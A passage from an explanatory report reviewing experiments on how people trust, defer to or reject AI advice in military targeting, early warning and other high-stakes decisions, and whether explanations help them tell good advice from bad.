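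In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the participant's. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right.

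| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than coin tosses. Their first answers were usually right, so a random challenge was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

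The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when the disagreement appeared in a text box beside a plain machine. People's confidence in their answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

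Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. But participants had little chance to do so in twelve rounds. If a participant was right 65% of the time and the robot had really been right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they would have disagreed in 41% of rounds, or about 5 out of 12. The random robot disagreed in 6. It would also have been sensible for a participant who believed those accuracy figures to switch, since the robot would be right in 68% of disagreements.

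Participants had no good reason to think that the robot was accurate. It had agreed with them in a single practice round, and they knew nothing else about its record. Even so, the online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.9. An officer who receives new software with no test results is in much the same position, and these experiments suggest that many people would guess that the software works well.

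The reversal rates would probably be different in another task. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people would feel neither certain nor lost, which left plenty of room for the robot to influence them. Most versions of the robot also objected again before the decision to fire if a participant kept to an answer it had disputed. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military target identification.

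### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian experiment used more realistic pictures. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. In August and September 2024, each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers. They could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end. They were told to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and that some civilians in the area carried weapons.

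The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had boxes around objects, with labels, imitating Athena AI, a system that identifies objects in military video. The labels were right in some clips and wrong in others. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or sex, and the picture quality.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly, but what the stranger was carrying often did. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper version of the first set, participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they shot about seven in ten of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their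 own eyes more than the labels. On these figures, participants often misjudged what they saw, and a correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes if they had used it.

In the second set of clips, about 95% of decisions were right, so the labels had little room to improve them. Wrong labels could still have made decisions worse, but they had no detectable effect either.

Dobos and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have ignored the labels from the start because they had been told the labels could be inaccurate. That probably contributed, but Holbrook's robot also told people it could be wrong, and they followed it anyway. The labels were also easier to ignore than the robot's advice because they named objects on the screen and did not recommend shooting or holding fire, so a gunner still had to judge the stranger's intentions.

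The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 81 participants made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. If correct labels had raised the share of right decisions about people with cameras from 29% to 37%, the experiment could easily have missed it. The researchers also did not record what each participant would have decided without the label, so nobody can count how often a gunner's own judgement conflicted with the software's label.

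### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the largest of the military experiments. They recreated the interface and functions of an AI system used in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description that predates the results, outlined two possible outcomes. Personnel might defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would be held responsible for its errors.

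*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Personnel were less ready to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the AI than when it came from a human analyst, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). The second experiment added explanations, which reduced the aversion and led personnel to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, describes these explanations as three pieces of source data behind each target.

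The study measures whether people prefer advice from human analysts or from an AI. It cannot show how many good targets they refused or how many bad ones they approved, because approving a strike on an imaginary target can't be marked right or wrong as identifying an aircraft can. Strictly, a preference for human analysts is algorithm aversion only if the AI is at least as good as the analysts. Participants who thought the AI was worse may have been exercising ordinary caution.

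The same rule could explain the effect of collateral damage. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for striking is 80%, as in the earlier example, so the officer would strike a target identified by either source. If expected civilian deaths make a wrongful strike eight times as bad, the threshold rises to 89%, and the officer would strike only a target identified by a human analyst. The officer's opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but it affects the decision only when more civilians are at risk.

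Explanations may have narrowed the gap by letting participants judge the target from the source data, which made it less important who had proposed it. They may also have made weak cases look solid, as source data can do, particularly if the sources repeat one another. The commenter on Schneier's blog adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. None of those traits makes a target more likely to be real, so a higher approval rate is not in itself a sign of better judgement.

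### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in what people could check for themselves and what the researchers counted.

| Study | What people could check | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | An aircraft seen for a few seconds, with features partly or wholly hidden | Changes of answer after right or wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same, but mainly the easier rounds | Wrong advice followed, and right advice not followed |
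| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a symbol | Changes of answer after random disagreement |
| Dobos and colleagues | A video that ran until they decided | Right and wrong decisions to shoot |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Source data, in the second experiment | Approval of strikes |

People may defer to AI more when they have less evidence of their own to check it against. They deferred most often in Holbrook's experiments, where the symbol that decided the answer had disappeared and they had only a faint memory of it. In the Australian experiment, where the stranger was in plain view, they ignored the AI. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and mostly kept their correct answers. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gives some support to this explanation, because participants switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3 percentage points. But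 the harder rounds always came second, so tiredness or habit could account for part of the difference.

Seeing the evidence made people harder to influence, but it did not always make them right, as the decisions about people with cameras show. An officer who looks at a building and sees a clinic is in a similar position to the Australian gunners, and may stick to that judgement whether or not the software is right. A head of government who reads a forecast of war is closer to Holbrook's participants, with little other evidence to weigh against it.

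The stakes seem to matter mainly when the AI's advice favours killing. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the AI when civilians were at risk. Holbrook's participants deferred far more, but their odds of reversing an answer were also about 1.6 times as high when the first answer had been "enemy" as when it had been "civilian". An AI that advises restraint may therefore meet less resistance than one that recommends a strike. That would protect civilians from some of the AI's errors, but it could also lead a crew to dismiss a real attack on the advice of faulty software.

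Only the West Point study compared soldiers and civilians on the same task, and its result suggests that cadets are harder to mislead. The two experiments with civilians found the most switching, but that does not by itself show that civilians defer to machines more than soldiers do, because no one has given soldiers Holbrook's memory task or shown the Australian clips to civilians. The military participants in the American and Australian experiments were trainees, and mid-career officers may behave differently, as Kahn and colleagues point out.

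*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), another experiment with American cadets, found that a robot adviser could influence them as much as a human one. The 62 cadets spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser on simulated command tasks. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

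Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but those with a robot adviser changed their minds about as often as those with a human one. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Still, the results seem to conflict with the Israeli finding. This may be because the American cadets knew their adviser well and could weigh its argument about lives saved for themselves. The Israeli personnel had to rely on someone else's claim about a target, so the reliability of the source may have mattered more to them.

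The Israeli result is also consistent with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Suppose officers approve 95% of the targets that human analysts propose and 85% of those an AI proposes, but only 70% of the targets from either source are real. The officers are warier of the AI, yet they wrongly approve at least 15 of every 100 targets it proposes. Comparing approval rates in an experiment would show aversion to the AI, even though an investigator who visited the sites afterwards would conclude that the officers had deferred to it too much.

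## How trust breaks down and recovers after a disputed recommendation

These experiments recorded what people did with advice, but not how they treated a system after it had visibly failed. In a military unit, one disputed or failed recommendation can change how everyone uses a system. When a whole unit or government loses confidence in the system this way, that is a trust crisis.

### How one dispute changes a unit

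Suppose the officer in the invented case asks why the building scored 87%. Nobody can explain the score, and the argument takes up six of the ten minutes. The officer refuses the strike and the vehicles leave. That night rockets hit a friendly base, and the staff conclude that the building was a command post after all. The rockets may have come from somewhere else, but within a week other officers who have heard the story are approving targets they would have questioned before.

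If the officer had approved the strike and photographs had shown dead patients, the unit might have stopped using the system even for spotting tanks in open desert, where it is reliable.

One outcome should rarely change a unit's trust in a system by much. One more error lowers the system's record from 90.0% to 89.9% if it has labelled 540 of 600 test buildings correctly, and from 70% to 67% if it has labelled 14 of 20 correctly. A failure deserves a stronger reaction if its cause affects other cases too. For example, if the system mislabelled a clinic because of its radio mast, it may mislabel other clinics where aid agencies have put masts. The unit has to find the cause before it can know this.

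### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments with civilians, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecast either how well business students had done, using data from their applications, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model was, some saw how accurate their own forecasts were, and others saw both or neither. In most of the experiments, they then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

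The largest experiment had 1,036 participants, and *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of its data, confirms the published result. Among participants who had seen no forecasts, 54% chose the model, as did 60% of those who had seen only their own forecasts. The share was 44% among those who had seen only the model's forecasts and 42% among those who had seen both. Seeing the model perform therefore reduced support for it by about 15 percentage points, although many people still chose it.

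Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people actually got about 2. Participants who saw their own errors lost little confidence in themselves. Their mistake was choosing human forecasts over the model's, which were more accurate.

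Later research suggests that people's general dislike of AI is weak. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in consumer research and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied a lot with the setting. According to MIT Sloan, another analysis, covering more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task needs no personal touch. Many military tasks, such as recognising a tank, probably fit that description. Officers may therefore start out trusting the software because they believe it is more capable than a person, and a visible error would undermine that belief.

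### When the error comes and how trust returns

Dietvorst's participants usually had to commit to one forecaster for all the rounds that counted. People seem more forgiving when they can decide again each time. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice. An AI error lowered trust whether it came early or late, but trust soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. People who have already seen a system do well may treat a later mistake as an exception.

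In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked people to forecast river levels and decide how high to stack sandbags. In the first of ten rounds, the advice was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. Half the group believed the advice came from an algorithm, and half believed it came from an expert. The researchers found no sign that people punished the algorithm more than the expert immediately after the bad advice, and over the following rounds use of the algorithm grew faster than use of the expert. With only 87 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The screen showed the adviser's average past error each time, which may have helped people see the bad round as unusual.

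*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one severe error at the very end lowered trust in an AI. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images, with one false alarm or none, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In the military version, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe false alarm on the last image than after no error. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

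This result is consistent with Kahr and colleagues, because people who saw the error last did not see the AI do well again afterwards. It is also weak evidence that people judge military errors more harshly. The same comparison in the social media version found a drop of 0.55 points that was not statistically significant, but with only about 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real drop of that size.

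A statement from a system or its maker after a failure also affects trust. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged an AI's labels for shapes or animals. The AI was right 80% of the time, then 20%, then 80% again. Before the last phase, some participants read an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice of a model update, while the others read nothing.

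During the bad phase, trust in the AI had fallen by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale for shapes and 0.70 for animals. The update notice left trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, roughly the whole amount lost. An apology also helped, while trust was lowest after a denial. All the groups saw an equally accurate AI in the last phase, so the differences between them came from the messages alone. A supplier could regain an army's trust by announcing an update, whether or not the new version had fixed the fault. To check that it had, the army could test the new version on the cases the old one got wrong, and on similar cases its developers have not seen.

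TU Dortmund describes an experiment with 261 people in which a chatbot failed. Explanations and human-like responses such as apologies were about equally good at restoring the trust people reported, but people who got explanations were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A questionnaire after a failure may therefore not show whether people are relying on the system again.

All these studies tested individuals, mostly for less than an hour, but a trust crisis also spreads through stories and orders. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future experiments measure trust before and after people see a system's recommendations. An army could measure trust the same way in whole units during exercises.

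### Why an unexplained failure affects everything

Users who do not know why one output failed cannot tell which others have the same fault. Suppose a unit has 100 labels awaiting a decision after a failed strike. Fifteen are based on a single old map entry, and 8 of those are wrong, while only 2 of the other 85 are wrong. If the staff learn that the map entry caused the failure, they can recheck those 15 labels and find 8 of the 10 errors. Fifteen labels chosen at random would contain only one or two errors on average. If the staff do not learn the cause, they have to recheck all 100 labels, discard them all, including the 90 correct ones, or carry on as before.

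When people can't check an AI's answer, they judge it by the answers they can check. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, participants could easily tell when the AI mislabelled a familiar shape or animal, but not when it mislabelled an obscure one. The odds that they accepted its label for an obscure item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly as if it had just mislabelled one. This is sensible only if an AI that is more accurate on familiar items is also more accurate on obscure ones. An officer who sees the software mistake a truck for a tank may start to doubt its labels for buildings, even though those could come from a separate model.

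*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites research suggesting that people avoid even superior algorithms partly because they see them as black boxes. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that transparency might either reassure people or make it obvious that the algorithm will sometimes be wrong.

### Who gets the blame

Officers also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. Suppose an officer expects three times as much blame for overruling a system that proves right as for obeying one that proves wrong. The officer then minimises expected blame by obeying whenever the system is more than 25% likely to be right. In the earlier example, a strike was justified only above 80%, so between 25% and 80% an officer protecting their career would approve a strike that wasn't justified. If obeying a wrong system instead brought three times as much blame as overruling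 a right one, the officer's threshold would be 75%, much closer to 80%.

There is little evidence on whether people are blamed more for wrongly overruling an AI or for wrongly following it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. This could discourage officers from using AI at all. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports that when human experts gave advice alongside an AI assistant, errors in the advice lowered people's opinion of the expert's competence and made them less willing to use the expert or the system again. Both findings suggest that professionals who work with an AI can lose standing, but neither compares someone who overruled a machine with someone who obeyed it.

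Whether people trust the system more or less after a dispute probably depends on which mistake they can see. In strikes on buildings, the visible mistake is usually following a wrong recommendation, but in air defence it may be overruling a correct one. An army could reduce the pressure to avoid the more visible mistake by reviewing some decisions that turned out well, not just those that ended badly.

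### An AI warning of nuclear attack

A head of government could face such a conflict with only minutes to decide. An AI early-warning system might report an incoming nuclear attack, and the leader's advisers might doubt the report but be unable to say what triggered it. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 before the warning, and the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 comparable situations without one. The warning would raise the chance of a real attack to about 9%.

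An independent check could change this figure more than an argument about the software could. If a radar detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no attack, a detection would raise the chance that the attack is real to 64%, and no detection would lower it to 1%. But if the AI had already used the radar's data, checking the radar would add little or nothing.

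Nobody knows the real values of these rates. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. Horowitz fears that an overconfident watch officer might leave the judgement to the machine, or that a government might remove the officer altogether. James Johnson, writing for CSIS, argues that people defer to machines more under stress and time pressure, and may come to treat AI as an authority even when other information contradicts it.

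Some argue that AI could also make nuclear crises safer. Horowitz notes that faster detection could give a leader more time to think, and that armed forces have strong reasons to test their warning systems and keep control of their weapons. He expects countries that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, because they lose less by waiting. A leader can also take steps short of launching, such as calling the other government or putting forces on alert, though the other side may see an alert as preparation to attack.

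Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to settle the question. Petrov's decision is a single case that didn't involve machine learning, and Payne's simulated nuclear crises had no human players. Johnson cites studies of deference under pressure, but no experiment could reproduce what a leader would feel in the minutes of a real crisis.

In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. These commitments mean a person will be able to disagree with an AI system's recommendation, but they do not help that person decide whether to believe it.

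Trust might also be slow to return after a false alarm. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people expect too much of a new technology at first and may later trust it too little. In the experiments by Kahr and Leffrang, people's trust recovered because they saw good advice after the bad. An early-warning system can correctly detect missile tests and space launches, but people have almost no chance to see whether it can recognise a real attack.

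### Ban, mandate or second check

After a crisis, an institution can stop using the system, order staff to follow it, or require a second check when a person disagrees with it. In the second check, another analyst settles the dispute. The table shows how many decisions would be correct under each policy in 100 cases with two equally likely answers, if the officer and the analyst are each right 80% of the time and all errors are independent.

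| Rule | If the system is right 90% of the time | If the system is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the system | 80 | 80 |
| Always follow it | 90 | 70 |
| Second check on disputes | 93 | 86 |

The second check gives the best results in both columns, so it suits a unit that does not know how good its system is. It requires 26 extra reviews per 100 cases with the better system and 38 with the worse one, and an air defence crew may not have time for any. It also misses cases where the officer and the system make the same mistake, and it adds little if the analyst uses the same outdated map. After Minab, Central Command kept Maven and added checks. The Patriot batteries' second look in 2003, however, failed when an order made the launchers ready to fire.

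Requiring officers to follow the system's recommendations is quick and may protect them from blame, but it removes their reason to record disagreements that could reveal a fault in the system. Banning the system prevents its mistakes from doing further harm, but the unit loses its good advice and stops seeing the successes that might restore trust. An army can still gather evidence of those successes by running the suspended system without showing its output to decision-makers, then comparing its recommendations with what investigators later find.

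## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

In the Israeli experiment, explanations made personnel less wary of an AI's targets, and in TU Dortmund's chatbot study, explanations kept people using a system that had failed. Neither result shows that explanations improved decisions. When people disagree with an AI, a useful explanation makes them more likely to accept its advice if it is right and to reject it if it is wrong.

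Suppose an officer faces 100 conflicts with a system that is right in 60 of them. The table gives invented results for three displays.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 36 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 60 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 64 |
| With an informative explanation | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 80 |

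The persuasive explanation leads to four more correct decisions, but only because the system is right more often than it is wrong. If every recommendation is to strike, this explanation prevents 12 missed strikes and causes 8 wrongful ones. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed one, the explanation does more harm than good. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful.

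### Mazes, puzzles and law-school questions

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. But in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce overreliance. They ran five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

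Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they might gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives an example from earlier research on reading comprehension, where people could check the AI's work by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. The two were equally hard, so it is not surprising that people simply accepted the AI's decision.

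In 2026 Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues found that explanations helped with one task but not another. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

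The researchers then gave similar puzzles to 100 people in five groups. People who received a written explanation accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer only 16.2% of the time. For another group, which saw the AI's estimated probability of being right instead of an explanation, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. At these rates, the written explanation would produce more correct answers than the probability only if the AI were right more than about 72% of the time.

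With only 20 people per group, these differences could be due to chance. According to SmarterArticles, Cohen and colleagues first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", but gave it a more cautious title in August. In the revised version, they conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

Their experiment with questions from the American law school admission test supports that conclusion. Eighty people answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a probability got 47.0%. Those who read explanations by human experts got 55.5% right, and those who read a language model's explanations got 72.5%.

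The language model's explanation also seems to have helped people both reject the AI's bad advice and accept its good advice. People who read the explanation recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw a probability. If "recovered" means giving the right answer when the AI was wrong, the overall scores imply that those who read the explanation were right about 89% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 55% for the probability group.

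A likely reason is that readers could test the explanation against the question. If the explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, they can reread the passage to check. They have to turn a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes to check it, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. But the AI model and the style of explanation also differed between the two tasks, so the experiments cannot prove that this was the cause.

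### Written reasons in an innovation contest

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on real decisions at MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with social aims. In the study, 228 people screened 48 entries to a health equity challenge. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or with the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

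Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed its advice 12 points more often if they saw its written reasons than if they saw only the recommendation. When the grounds were factual, the written reasons made no significant difference. A screener can check a factual claim against the application, but a fluent opinion about an entry's quality is much harder to disprove.

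Mouse tracking also hints that checking matters. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 gave factual grounds for rejection were more likely to override it, especially if they had its written reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the advice.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues analyse 3,002 decisions from the same experiment and report that screeners did better with AI than without it, but no better with written reasons than with the recommendation alone. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a 2026 version of the study, the recommendation alone improved decisions but adding written reasons removed the benefit. Screeners who saw the reasons made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, and turned down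 more entries that a panel of experts thought should advance.

That panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone. A "wrong" decision in this experiment is one that those four experts disagreed with, and experts can misjudge new ideas too. The study is stronger evidence that written reasons persuade people than that they mislead them. Okoone also reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendations and 54% when they did not, so more than half of their decisions would probably have matched the AI's anyway.

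Military planning software could have a similar effect. If it generates a convincing argument against a good plan, staff may discard the plan before the commander sees it.

### Beginners, doctors and quiz players

Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and non-experts. But they counted people with ties to MIT Solve as experts, including its employees and financial sponsors, and these people may be no better than others at checking a claim about medicine.

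*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes an experiment on skin disease in which medical training mattered. Primary care providers and people without medical training saw images of skin conditions along with an AI's diagnosis. Some also received an explanation, such as a heat map or a paragraph from a language model. The untrained participants became more accurate, but mostly because they deferred to the AI. They trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing.

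The clinicians were better at recognising the AI's mistakes, and they did best when they saw only its diagnosis. They may have known enough to check the diagnosis against the image themselves, in which case an explanation would only have given them more to read. The officer who has studied drone images for fifteen years may be in a similar position with a picture of a building, but would be more like the untrained participants when reading an explanation based on radio traffic.

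People with relevant knowledge can still benefit from an explanation that points them to specific evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

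One team faced a conflict much like the officer's. One AI gave the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations and preferred the second because it cited the text of the question. They switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used wording similar to the question's, though these features were poor signs of a correct answer. The best signs were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question. Of the features that Gor and colleagues examined, only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. An intelligence report with many quotations may similarly look well supported, even if none of them helps show what the building is for.

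The study does not prove that citing clues caused the better decisions, because the AIs that cited clues may also have been better at answering. Players credited an explanation for only 4.4% of the answers they revised with AI help. They much more often credited agreement between AIs (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%). Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

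### When the AI chooses differently in triage

Disagreeing with an AI may lower people's trust in it before they read its reasons. A pilot study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, examined this in medical triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme develops software that could make such decisions without a person when trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right.

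Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. Each participant chose between casualties in a series of written scenarios. They then saw an artificial decision-maker either match or oppose their choices in very similar scenarios, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another always saw the explanation, and a third received none.

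In the group with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. For example, if half the ratings after a mismatch were "agree" or better, about 65% of the ratings after a match would be. People without explanations tended to give lower ratings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In Smith and colleagues' analysis, the effect of explanations on trust did not differ significantly between cases where people's choices matched the AI's and cases where they differed. This does not support their conclusion that explanations mainly strengthened trust among people who already agreed with the AI, and the estimates point the other way. Compared with having the button, having no explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating by about 36% when the choices differed and by about 10% when they matched. The study therefore leaves open whether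 explanations can persuade someone who disagrees.

There is stronger evidence that disagreement lowers trust, and some loss of trust would be reasonable if the dispute were about facts. But the triage choices had no right answer, and participants only rated their trust, so the study cannot show whether an explanation would have helped anyone reject bad advice.

### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Experiments in which people direct unmanned vehicles come closer to the work of a military headquarters. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed a simulated group of different unmanned vehicles on military missions, and a software agent recommended plans that were sometimes wrong. The display showed basic information about the plans, the same information with the agent's reasoning, or the same information with both its reasoning and its uncertainty. With more information,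 participants accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. They did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

Here the agent's reasons helped participants tell good advice from bad, which written rationales did not do at MIT Solve. The participants had information about the mission, so they could check the agent's reasons against it. The tasks were also simple enough for the researchers to decide in advance which plan was right. A real staff would have to compare many more factors, and an enemy might have planted some of the information.

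Results across many fields are less encouraging. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. That average could hide opposite effects if, for example, explanations helped with law-school questions but hurt with visual puzzles.

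### Explaining a system's limits beforehand

Before anyone uses a system, an army could also explain where it tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, some learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Other groups saw examples of high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions or both, and one group saw no examples.

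The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. It sometimes brought people's ratings of individual predictions closer to the AI's actual performance than in the group that saw no examples, but it did not improve their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between participants. The set of cases people saw mattered much more. On average, it explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for what they had learned beforehand.

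People's ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions were right. Officers who use a system for months with as little feedback may not get better at judging its predictions either.

The warning was also hard to apply, because people who saw only one version of an image could not tell whether rotating it would have changed the prediction. A warning that the software misreads pictures taken from a low angle would be easier to use, because an officer can see the angle. Ventura and colleagues measured ratings of trust and accuracy rather than decisions, so their study cannot show whether even a usable warning would change people's decisions.

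### Reasons an officer can check in ten minutes

The earlier example shows why it matters that an officer can check an explanation. The system had a 69% chance of being right when it disagreed with the officer, and a strike was justified only above 80%. If the software can write an equally convincing paragraph for a right label and a wrong one, reading the paragraph should leave the officer's estimate at 69%, still too low to justify a strike.

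Suppose instead that the software names a detail it used to choose its label, such as a radio mast on the roof, and that another drone pass would confirm such details for 90% of right labels but only 40% of wrong ones. If the pass confirms the mast, the chance that the system is right rises to 84%, which is enough to justify the strike. If the pass shows only a flagpole, the chance falls to 27%. The explanation helps because it tells the officer what to check, and the result could either support the label or count against it.

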